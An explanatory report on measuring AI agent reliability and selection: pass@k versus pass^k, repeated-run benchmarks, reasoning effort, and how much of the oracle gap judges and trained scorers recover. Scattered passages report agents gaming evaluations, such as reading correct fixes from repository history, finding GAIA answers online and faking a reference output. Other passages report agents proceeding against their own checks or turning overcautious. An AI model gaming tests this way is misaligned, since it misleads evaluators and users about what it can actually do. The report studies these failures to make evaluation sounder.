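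Anthropic didn't state how many attempts it used to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 77.2% to 82%, so readers can't work out how much extra compute the gain took or how much of the oracle gap the selector recovered. News reports sometimes don't distinguish between the two scores. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* gave the 82% without mentioning multiple attempts, while R&D World explained the selection procedure and called 77.2% the more conservative baseline. Newer models have passed both scores without selection. Agentpedia lists Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 95.0% averaged over five attempts.

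Grok 3's 16-point gain shows that a simple selector can be very useful. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the system can vote by counting matching answers. Voting is much harder to use for code, because two correct patches for the same bug may have almost no lines in common.

OpenAI gave the single-attempt figure for SRE-Bench in its main results table and the four-attempt figure in the text, which seems a sensible way to report both. It also reported that the success rate of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 55.9% with one attempt to 68.7% with four. If every task had been equally hard for that model, four independent attempts would have raised the rate to 96%, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks.

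Readers can't tell from the number of attempts alone whether a developer averaged the results or counted the best one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports averages over eight attempts for physics and chemistry olympiad problems, but pass@8 for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. Google DeepMind used pass@8 for every model on that benchmark, so the comparison is at least even-handed. However, Gemini judged the answers, and under pass@8 a model gets credit for a problem if the judge wrongly accepts any one of its eight answers. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a model that was always wrong would score about 15%.

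Developers can also report the best setting instead of the best attempt. OpenAI states that its scores for GPT-6 Astra are the maximum at any effort level, the setting for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at all six levels on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In the set-up behind OpenAI's reported 99.9%, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the highest at "high" rather than "max". Taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance, though here by about three points at most. A user can choose "high" in advance, so this is a much milder form of selection than choosing the best attempt at each task after grading.

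### What counts as one attempt

Whether a result counts as one attempt or several depends on what counts as part of the system. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers, according to Google's description, quoted in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025). The user sees one answer, so Google can fairly call its success rate pass@1. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compares this pass@1 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with other models' best-of-32 results from the site matharena.ai. Deep Think's single attempt may also have included a lot of parallel work, so the other models' advantage may be smaller than the labels suggest.

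By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 82.0% is the pass@1 of a larger system made up of the model, the visible tests and the scoring model. Google's own SWE-bench system also makes several attempts and has the model re-score them, but the model card gives only one figure for it, 63.2%. Such scores are useful to a buyer who can get the whole system at a known price. Oracle pass@k can't be relabelled this way, because the hidden tests can't be part of the product.

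### When a proof checker makes the decision

An oracle, a verifier that never accepts a wrong output, removes the limit on the accuracy of accepted work, but few fields have one. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used verifiers and classed eight as having an oracle. All eight used proof checkers for mathematics. The other twelve relied on imperfect checks such as unit tests and model judges.

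A proof checker such as Lean reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. Lean checked the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The question is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down in three dimensions, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that the equations can break down in this way. The group found the proof 88 hours after the first agents were launched, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

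The 10,000 agents sent each other 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, so they didn't work independently and this was not a pass@10,000 result. OpenAI's staff also moved agents over from other Millennium problems after an early success on the related Euler equations, and combined the most useful insights from different groups. The effort was closer to one very large attempt, so dividing one proof by 10,000 agents wouldn't give a meaningful success rate. An estimate of the chance of success on the next famous problem should also count the other open Millennium problems, which the agents tried in the same effort without OpenAI announcing a solution.

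None of this affects the theorem. Someone has to find a proof only once, and anyone can then rerun the check. Failed proofs do no harm beyond their cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put that cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

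Lean settles whether the proof establishes the theorem as written in the file, but people still have to decide whether that theorem is the one they meant. The official problem has four versions. A and B state that smooth solutions always exist, and C and D state that they can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If the formal definition had left out the word "smooth", a proof could make the fluid infinitely fast by applying an infinite force, and Lean would accept it because the theorem as written would be true. Readers must therefore compare the formal definitions with the official problem and check that the file contains no unproved extra axioms. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof by hand. They must also settle matters that have no formal statement, such as how important the result is and who deserves credit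 for it.

Settling the formal statement before the search begins keeps the checker sound for the intended question. Brown and colleagues suggest extending proof checkers to more problems with a converter that translates informal mathematics into Lean. If every attempt included its own translation, some might misstate the problem as an easier one, and those attempts would be the most likely to produce a valid proof. The false-acceptance rate for the original question would no longer be zero, and the ceiling would apply again.

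## Repeated-run experiments: how often agents repeat a success

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, and often the agent's first attempt takes effect. If an agent issues the wrong refund, it doesn't help the customer that another attempt would have been correct. For such work, it matters whether an agent that can do a task will do it every time, and pass^k measures this.

### τ-bench, where pass^k began

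Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, for which they devised pass^k, in June 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but later benchmarks copied the design. τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from a written brief, for example to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent can read and change the company's database and has to follow its policies. An ambiguous brief could make the simulated customer ask for different things on different attempts. Yao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on every shop task and examined the tasks it rarely or never completed.

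GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others.

Rabanser and colleagues report that later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If a task's answer key is wrong, a good agent can fail every attempt, which looks like a lack of ability rather than a lack of consistency.

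### Twenty attempts at 507 office tasks

Li and colleagues scaled up this design in Thinkingbox-Bench, first published in August 2026. The 507 tasks come from five fictional businesses: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model. The table shows the seven models with the highest pass@1.

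| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 (20.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
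| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) |

The published pass^20 scores use the (c/n)^k shortcut, which inflates them, while the last column counts only tasks without a single failure. Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception, because its published 47.53% is exactly 241 divided by 507, so the fair comparison is 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 against 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20 by either method.

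Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close on pass@1 to rank confidently, but Opus 5 succeeded in every run on almost twice as many tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, GPT-6 Astra solved 64% in every run, Claude Opus 5 60%, GPT-5.4 28%, and Kimi-K3 14%. A single success by Kimi-K3 is therefore little reason to trust it with that task.

The agent may not have caused every failure, because Li and colleagues also count server errors and other technical faults as failures. In a sample of 9,157 conversations, 63 ended in such an error. At that rate, an agent that never made a mistake would still fail at least once in twenty attempts on about 13% of tasks.

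The simulated customer also words its replies differently each time and sometimes makes things up. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The judges flagged 10.4% of replies in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5, so the simulated customer may account for some of the difference in consistency between the two models.

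Real customers could be harder to deal with than the simulated one, which never changes its mind or becomes uncooperative. Li and colleagues also don't claim that their synthetic tasks are representative of office work. But most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, and some might do better with more.

### Failures that end cleanly

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models and found that most ended without an error message to alert the company that it had to step in. In 85% of them the agent closed the conversation normally. In 81% it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67% the last tool response contained no error either. The database check found a wrong value in 78% of the failures and an unwanted extra change in 43%.

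If a company accepted every attempt that ended this cleanly and retried the rest, its false-acceptance rate would be 67%. For an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, the ceiling formula from the theory section then gives 69% correct among the accepted outputs, at best a small improvement over the 60% expected with no check. The company would also have to undo any changes from the rejected attempts before retrying.

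On average across models, four in five failures included a tool error or a fruitless search from which the agent didn't recover. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The bank's policy required the agent to handle this as a new access request, but the agent tried to upgrade the existing access directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel, and the agent never corrected its mistake.

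Wrong updates without a tool error made up only 10% of failures. This probably understates how often agents make wrong updates, because Li and colleagues put each failure in a single category and checked for tool errors first.

### Results on newer models

GPT-6 Astra is also consistent on programming tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a November 2026 benchmark of tasks written by experts, each model made five attempts per task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on 23.4% of attempts, slightly fewer than the 26.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but all five times on only nine of them. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. A user who can check several attempts would get more from Opus 5.5, but one who has to use the first attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra despite its slightly lower average.

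*ChiProgramBench* (2026) also tested the two models, on tasks where agents reconstruct a circuit by experimenting on its pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on five of 18 tasks, and Opus 5.5 did so on six. With guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra rose to seven and Opus 5.5 stayed at six. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to rank the models.

Agents have repeated their successes much more reliably on other benchmarks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with five attempts at each of 467 long sequences of software requests. The leading models' scores fell only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points from pass@1 to pass^5, and the highest pass^5 was 86.1%. Repeating a success five times is easier than repeating it twenty times, which explains part of the contrast with Thinkingbox-Bench. Still, the leading models seem quite dependable on this kind of work.

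The smaller models in *APIFlow-Bench* did not repeat their successes as reliably. GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3 points between pass@1 and pass^5. This problem was barely visible in pass@5, where all 19 models scored between 85.4% and 92.3%, while pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. A buyer who saw only pass@5 would have little reason to pay for a better model.

Some results fall in between. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^3, 78.8%, on 17 engineering simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026). In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one success in five attempts, but only 12 of them had five successes.

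### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

To find out whether reliability improves as models do, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and at each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

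The reliability score calculated from these tests averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). It leaves out safety so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

Data from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, can be used to check how much of this gap depends on the scales. Accuracy is 16.7% for the least accurate agent and 80.0% for the most accurate, while their reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85. Weak agents start with a high reliability score because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the fifteen. A fairer comparison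 is the share of the weaker agent's shortfall from a perfect score that the stronger agent eliminates, which is 76% for accuracy and 52% for reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

The outcome-consistency score, the (2p − 1)^2 measure from the first section, needed a correction. In the first version, a small-sample adjustment pushed the score of every task with mixed results below zero, and the formula then raised it to zero. Four successes in five attempts therefore scored the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three.

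Even with five attempts, the score overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but chance often produces lopsided results, so its score from five attempts averages 0.2.

The Princeton researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained the answer alongside the question and online copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up answers can be accurate and consistent without being able to do the tasks.

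The study covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Another scaffold might produce a different pattern. Rabanser and colleagues also set randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it, so the results may overestimate reliability for users who need more randomness to get the best accuracy.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

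Two imperfect models can be equally accurate and still differ in consistency as much as agents A and B from the first section. A's failures recur on the same tasks, which makes them much easier to debug. A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so improving accuracy could eventually make separate work on reliability unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

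An agent with Claude Opus 5's pass@1 of 66.5% could have a pass^20 anywhere from 0.03%, if it is like B, to 66.5%, if it is like A. This range narrows as pass@1 approaches 100%, but an agent needs a pass@1 of about 99.75% to guarantee a pass^20 of 95%.

Accuracy and consistency don't have to rise together, and the evidence is mixed on whether they do in practice. *APIFlow-Bench* supports the link, since its small models lost the most. *Thinkingbox-Bench* is evidence against it, because GPT-6 Astra had a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4 but succeeded every time on 103 more tasks. Accuracy probably gives a useful first estimate of consistency, but a buyer who needs consistency should measure it directly.

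### How far a score moves between identical tests

Most published scores come from a single attempt at each task, which makes even pass@1 uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded ten complete runs of SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve set-ups. The highest and lowest scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, scored between 60.6% and 66.6% with randomness set to zero.

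The standard deviation of a score was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, two tests of the same agent would differ by three points or more about one time in six, so a three-point improvement based on one attempt per task is weak evidence of progress. If testers averaged five attempts per task, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 comparisons.

Setting randomness to zero can make an agent worse. In one scaffold, doing so lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a smaller coding model, from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its scores varied as much as before. In the other scaffold, with randomness on, it had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. These models are all weaker than today's leading models, so the figures may not apply to those.

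A steady overall score can also hide erratic results on individual tasks, because good luck on some tasks cancels out bad luck on others. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied by only ±0.4 across repeated runs, the least of any model, but its results on individual tasks varied the most.

### Reasoning effort

Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it acts. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, reported a large benefit from more reasoning. Agents tried 90 times to build the same web application, a shared board for team meetings, from one detailed specification. A person checked 14 features and, when something failed, told the agent what had gone wrong but not how to fix it.

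At the "high" setting, Claude Opus 4.7 got every feature right the first time in 5 of 18 attempts (28%). At "xhigh" it did so in 16 of 18 (89%) and cost 9% to 29% more. Giving the agent a tool for testing the application in a browser raised the cost by 42% to 68% and didn't make the agent more reliable. The most common fault was in packaging the application to run on another machine, which a tool that tests the visible page can't fix.

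Scores after the corrections did not show most of these differences. Three Claude models averaged about 41 of 42 points, even though they often needed help to reach that score. This may be acceptable for a developer who is present to send the corrections, but the corrected scores are little help in predicting what the agent would deliver unattended.

The rise from 28% to 89% comes from one model building one application, and Mehta didn't assign the settings at random. The rise also disappeared when the agent received a one-paragraph instruction to make the design attractive. It then produced one perfect result in six attempts at each setting. If those twelve attempts are included, the rise is still large, from 25% to 71%.

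Other tests of effort have had mixed results. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 17 of 25 programming tasks at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at xhigh, while the cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $3.62. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low, 19 at high and 17 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved six tasks it had failed at low effort, but only three of those successes recurred on a second attempt. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in game development, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 14.9% of tasks at low effort, 40.4% at high and 38.3% at maximum. More reasoning seems to help up to a point that varies by model and task.

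Some of the apparent benefit can also come from looking up the answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, some projects' version history contained the correct fix. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On a corrected version, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An agent that can look up the fix will probably repeat its success very reliably, but only on problems someone has already solved.

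### What fixed tasks leave out

Repeating a task reveals intermittent failures, but it can't distinguish a habit that produces the same wrong result every time from a lack of ability. If the grading doesn't check for the error, the agent may appear perfectly reliable. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied one such habit by giving agents factory data to analyse in several steps. An early check sometimes showed that a later step would be invalid, for instance because a measuring gauge was too imprecise.

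Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should continue and 19% of the time when they should stop or change course. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported a check's result and then ran the analysis that the check had ruled out. More attempts under the same instructions wouldn't have fixed this, but different instructions sometimes did. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping was allowed, the top-ranked agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should not proceed, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should continue, so the change also made it too cautious.

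Customers also make different requests and word them differently. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can behave the same way each time it retries one task and still approach each new task differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well when tools failed but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A high pass^k for one phrasing therefore doesn't guarantee success with another.

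Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation between attempts at one task from the variation between tasks and between broader scenarios, such as different kinds of customer request. Extra attempts reduce uncertainty about the tasks in the benchmark, but they don't show how an agent would handle kinds of request the benchmark lacks. A company with a fixed testing budget may therefore learn more from five attempts at each of 200 varied requests than from twenty attempts at each of 50.

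Consistency can also change over time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes two rounds of tests on a Claude Sonnet model with the same settings. In the first, 25.3% of 87 tasks gave varying results. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, 23 did (46.0%). A random selection of 50 would have contained about 13 such tasks. The cause is unclear, but a company that relies on a measured pass^k should repeat the measurement periodically, even if it hasn't changed anything itself.

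## Selection experiments: how much of the gain realistic selectors recover

Oracle-gap recovery measures how much of an oracle's advantage over a single attempt a selector obtains:

recovery = (selected − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

Here "selected" is the success rate of the attempts the selector picks. If pass@1 is 60%, pass@8 is 80% and the selected attempts succeed 70% of the time, recovery is 50%. Recovery is 0% on average for random picks, 100% for an oracle, and negative for a selector that tends to prefer bad attempts.

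The single-attempt rate, the selector's success rate and pass@k should all come from the same pool of attempts. When a study doesn't report pass@k, the other two rates still give a minimum for the share of the gap between single-attempt success and pass@k that the selector recovered, because pass@k can't exceed 100%. For example, majority voting raised Grok 3's AIME score by 16 percentage points out of a possible 22.7, so it recovered at least 70% of the gap.

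### Majority votes and trained scorers

A system has to group equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, before it can count a majority vote. On the harder problems in MATH, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had language models judge the solutions instead. Success rose from 48.8% to 71.2%, compared with 75.0% for an oracle. The judges therefore recovered 85% of the oracle's gain, substantially more than voting did.

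For code, where voting rarely works, an alternative is to train a model to recognise successful attempts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, did this with 2,438 programming tasks from Python projects that don't appear in SWE-bench:

1. They ran agents on the tasks and used the projects' tests to label each attempt a success or a failure.
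2. They trained a model on 1,318 attempts of each kind. It read the problem, the agent's actions and the final patch, and learned to answer yes or no to whether the agent had succeeded.
3. On new tasks, they scored each attempt as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), using the model's probabilities for the two answers, and submitted the attempt with the highest score.

The agent, weak by today's standards, solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Selecting with the scorer raised this to 29.8% with eight attempts and 32.0% with 16, while an oracle would have reached 37.8% and 42.8%. The scorer therefore recovered 53% of the oracle's gain with eight attempts and 51% with 16.

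The scorer did best when its training data included the agent's own attempts. When it was trained only on attempts by Claude and GPT models, the selected score levelled off at about 22%. A mixture that included the agent's own attempts reached 27% with the same training method.

Later scorers have improved on this design. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three scorers on the same pool of eight attempts per task from SWE-bench Verified, where pass@1 was 55.0%. Two older scorers raised success to 59.4% and 59.6%. The paper's own scorer, which writes out explicit verification steps before its verdict, raised it to 68.2%. The gap to the oracle was the same for all three because they shared a pool, so the new scorer recovered about three times as much of it as either older one. With one of the older scorers, success stopped rising after about five attempts, while with the new one it kept rising up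 to eight.

### A judge with finer scores

A general-purpose model can also judge attempts without special training. When simply asked to score each attempt, though, it often gives two attempts the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

Their solution averages the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model calculates for each before it writes one down. If it gives 15 a probability of 70% and 16 a probability of 30%, the average is 15.3. Another attempt with probabilities of 60% and 40% averages 15.4. A judge that writes down only the likeliest mark would give both attempts 15.

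In one example, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other stopped waiting, took its reference output from an altered copy of the database, and failed the hidden test. An ordinary judge scoring from 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt in 12 of 100 evaluations and tied in the other 88. With ties broken at random, it would be right about 56% of the time. Averaged marks on a 20-point scale identified the correct attempt 77% of the time.

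The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores two attempts at a time on three criteria: whether the agent met the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of errors. It repeats this eight times, and the system averages the scores and rescales them to between 0 and 1. If the resulting scores are R₁ and R₂, the first attempt earns 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)) of a win and the second earns the rest, so a narrow lead counts for less than a wide one.

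Comparing every pair among 20 attempts would take 190 comparisons per task. A shorter tournament reduces the number:

1. The system arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the judge has for one position.
2. It takes the leaders as reference attempts and compares every other attempt with them, and the leaders with each other.
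3. It submits the attempt with the highest average share of wins.

In a test with 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, pass@1 was 52.6%, and choosing an attempt by comparing all pairs raised success to 67.4%. A tournament with a single reference attempt reached 65.8% using a fifth of the comparisons. This saving disappears in small pools, because with three attempts the tournament compares every pair.

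### Critics followed by pairwise comparison

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector for code uses the critics and pairwise votes from the theory section. Choosing among eight attempts per task by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, it solved 76.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for an oracle.

The pairwise stage matters more as the pool grows. Sunkaraneni and colleagues increased the pool from two attempts to eight on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of problems on which the critics gave several attempts the same top score rose from 56% to 93%, so the scores alone could identify a single best attempt on fewer problems. Pairwise comparison recovered between 77% and 80% of the gap throughout.

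### Why the recovery rates are not a ranking

*SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on two other agents, using each agent's own model as the judge. The table combines these results with those above for coding and command-line agents.

| Selector | Benchmark | Attempts per task | pass@1 | Selected | pass@k | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
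| Trained scorer | SWE-bench Verified | 8 by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model | 20.6% | 29.8% | 37.8% | 53% |
| Trained scorer | SWE-bench Verified | 16 by the same model | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| Judge with averaged marks | SWE-bench Verified | 3, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Judge with averaged marks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
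| Judge with averaged marks | SWE-bench Verified | 3 by MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
| Judge with averaged marks | SWE-bench Verified | 3 by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |
| Critics, then pairwise comparison | SWE-bench Verified | 8 by GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

Each row has a different pool, and the judge models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that critics are three times as good as averaged marks. The same basic method recovered anywhere from 6% to 38%.

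Small gaps also make recovery rates very noisy. For MiniMax-M2.7 the gap is 6.7 points, so each extra point of success adds 15 points of recovery. The selected score varied by about 0.9 points between repetitions, which makes a recovery of 6% hard to distinguish from zero. Gaps can be much larger with weaker agents. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used two pools of 16 attempts per task from the same benchmark. Random picks succeeded 22.6% of the time in one pool, compared with 51.4% for an oracle, and 39.6% in the other, compared with 65.6%. In those pools, an extra point of success would add less than four points of recovery.

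The recovery estimate also depends on the baseline. The 67.0% for GPT-5.4 nano comes from a separate set of single attempts. If the eight attempts in the pool averaged 69%, recovery would be 74% instead of 78%.

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 76.1% in the mixed pool, while Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%. A company already using Opus 4.5 would have to run two more agents and a judge to gain 1.4 points, or seven tasks in 500.

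### Scout and the 98.9% oracle

Comparisons on a single pool are more informative, and in one of them a small specialised model did better than much larger judges. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter scorer, on 1,904 attempts in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. Scout learned to reason through an attempt step by step, and its score is the probability it assigns to the attempt being correct.

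Choosing among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, Scout raised success from 81.8% for a random pick to 90.2%. On the same attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% as the judge, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9%, slightly worse than random. An April post by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reports 86.4% for an earlier version of their method, apparently on the same pool. Scout recovered at least 46% of the gap between a random pick and an oracle, since it would have recovered that much even if the oracle could solve every task.

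Most of Scout's training attempts came from Terminal-Bench, which probably helped it there. Its scores rose less elsewhere, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, a set of biological data analyses not included in Scout's training.

Kwok and colleagues also calculated that an oracle choosing from every attempt on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks, or all but one of the 89. Almost every task has therefore been solved by at least one existing agent. But the attempts come from many companies' systems, which no ordinary user runs side by side, and on the hardest tasks a selector might have to find one success among many failures. These are reasons not to expect a slightly better judge to raise the score from 90.2% to 98.9%.

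### Pools, information and shared errors

A selector can't succeed on a task if every attempt in the pool is wrong. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' system failed 118 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, and on 105 of those all eight patches were wrong, so a perfect selector would have solved only 13 more. Extra attempts by the same agent would have helped even less, since doubling the pool to 16 raised a perfect selector's score by one task. A perfect selector would have gained more from the mixed pool in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, where the actual selector chose a wrong patch on 31 tasks that had a correct one available.

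The information a judge receives can matter as much as the method. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this with a fixed pool of patches by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, changing only whether the comparator could see the rest of the project's code. With that access, it picked the correct patch from a mixed pair 59% of the time instead of 54%, counting ties as half. The success rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and recovery rose from 24% to 40%. This is the clearest evidence on why recovery varies, because the attempts and the oracle stayed the same. It also fits the theoretical result that a comparator only slightly better than chance can improve selection substantially, though most of the gap remained.

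A direct check sometimes makes the judge unnecessary. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, checking the proposed plans against the task recovered essentially the whole gap. On the hard part of miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs, a learned selector raised success from 19.5% to 25.0%, recovering 43% of the gap. The evidence for that gain is inconclusive (p = 0.064), and anyone who can run the proof checker could use it instead to get the oracle's 32.3%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found cases where a simple rule beat a weak judge, and where a judge with misguided preferences did worse than no selection.

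Asking the same judge again adds little new information. On pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the successful one 74.7% of the time after one evaluation and 77.5% after averaging 16. Kwok and colleagues attribute the levelling off to biases that recur on the harder examples. When they gave Gemini an analysis of both attempts written by GPT-5.5, a single evaluation was right 80.1% of the time, more often than the average of 16 evaluations without the analysis.

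Different judges can also correct each other's errors. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into a stronger one. The benefit depends on how much the verifiers' mistakes differ. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent judges, which suggests that the benefit can be much smaller than the number of verifiers implies.

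### Choosing steps instead of finished attempts

A selector that compares finished attempts must wait for all of them to finish, and it is no use when each attempt has irreversible effects. Instead, the agent can propose several possible next actions, have a judge score them, and carry out only the highest-scoring one. If the agent proposes a wrong refund and the judge scores another action higher, the refund is not issued.

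Zou and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.7 judge three of its own proposals at every step. Attempts became shorter, at 39 steps instead of 46, but they cost 3.35 times as much, and the success rate fell slightly, from 75.5% to 75.3%.

An earlier comparison, with one run per variant, produced mixed results. One version that checked every step reached 76.2%, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The score fell much further, to 70.2%, when the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was instructed to vary them. Zou and colleagues suggest that producing alternatives on demand interfered with how the agent explored and repaired the code.

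Zou and colleagues' final system rarely intervenes. A small model scores the agent's proposed action, and the agent takes that action if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. To train the small model, they collected competing actions at many points in successful attempts, carried out each one to see its effect, and had GPT-5.6 rate the actions.

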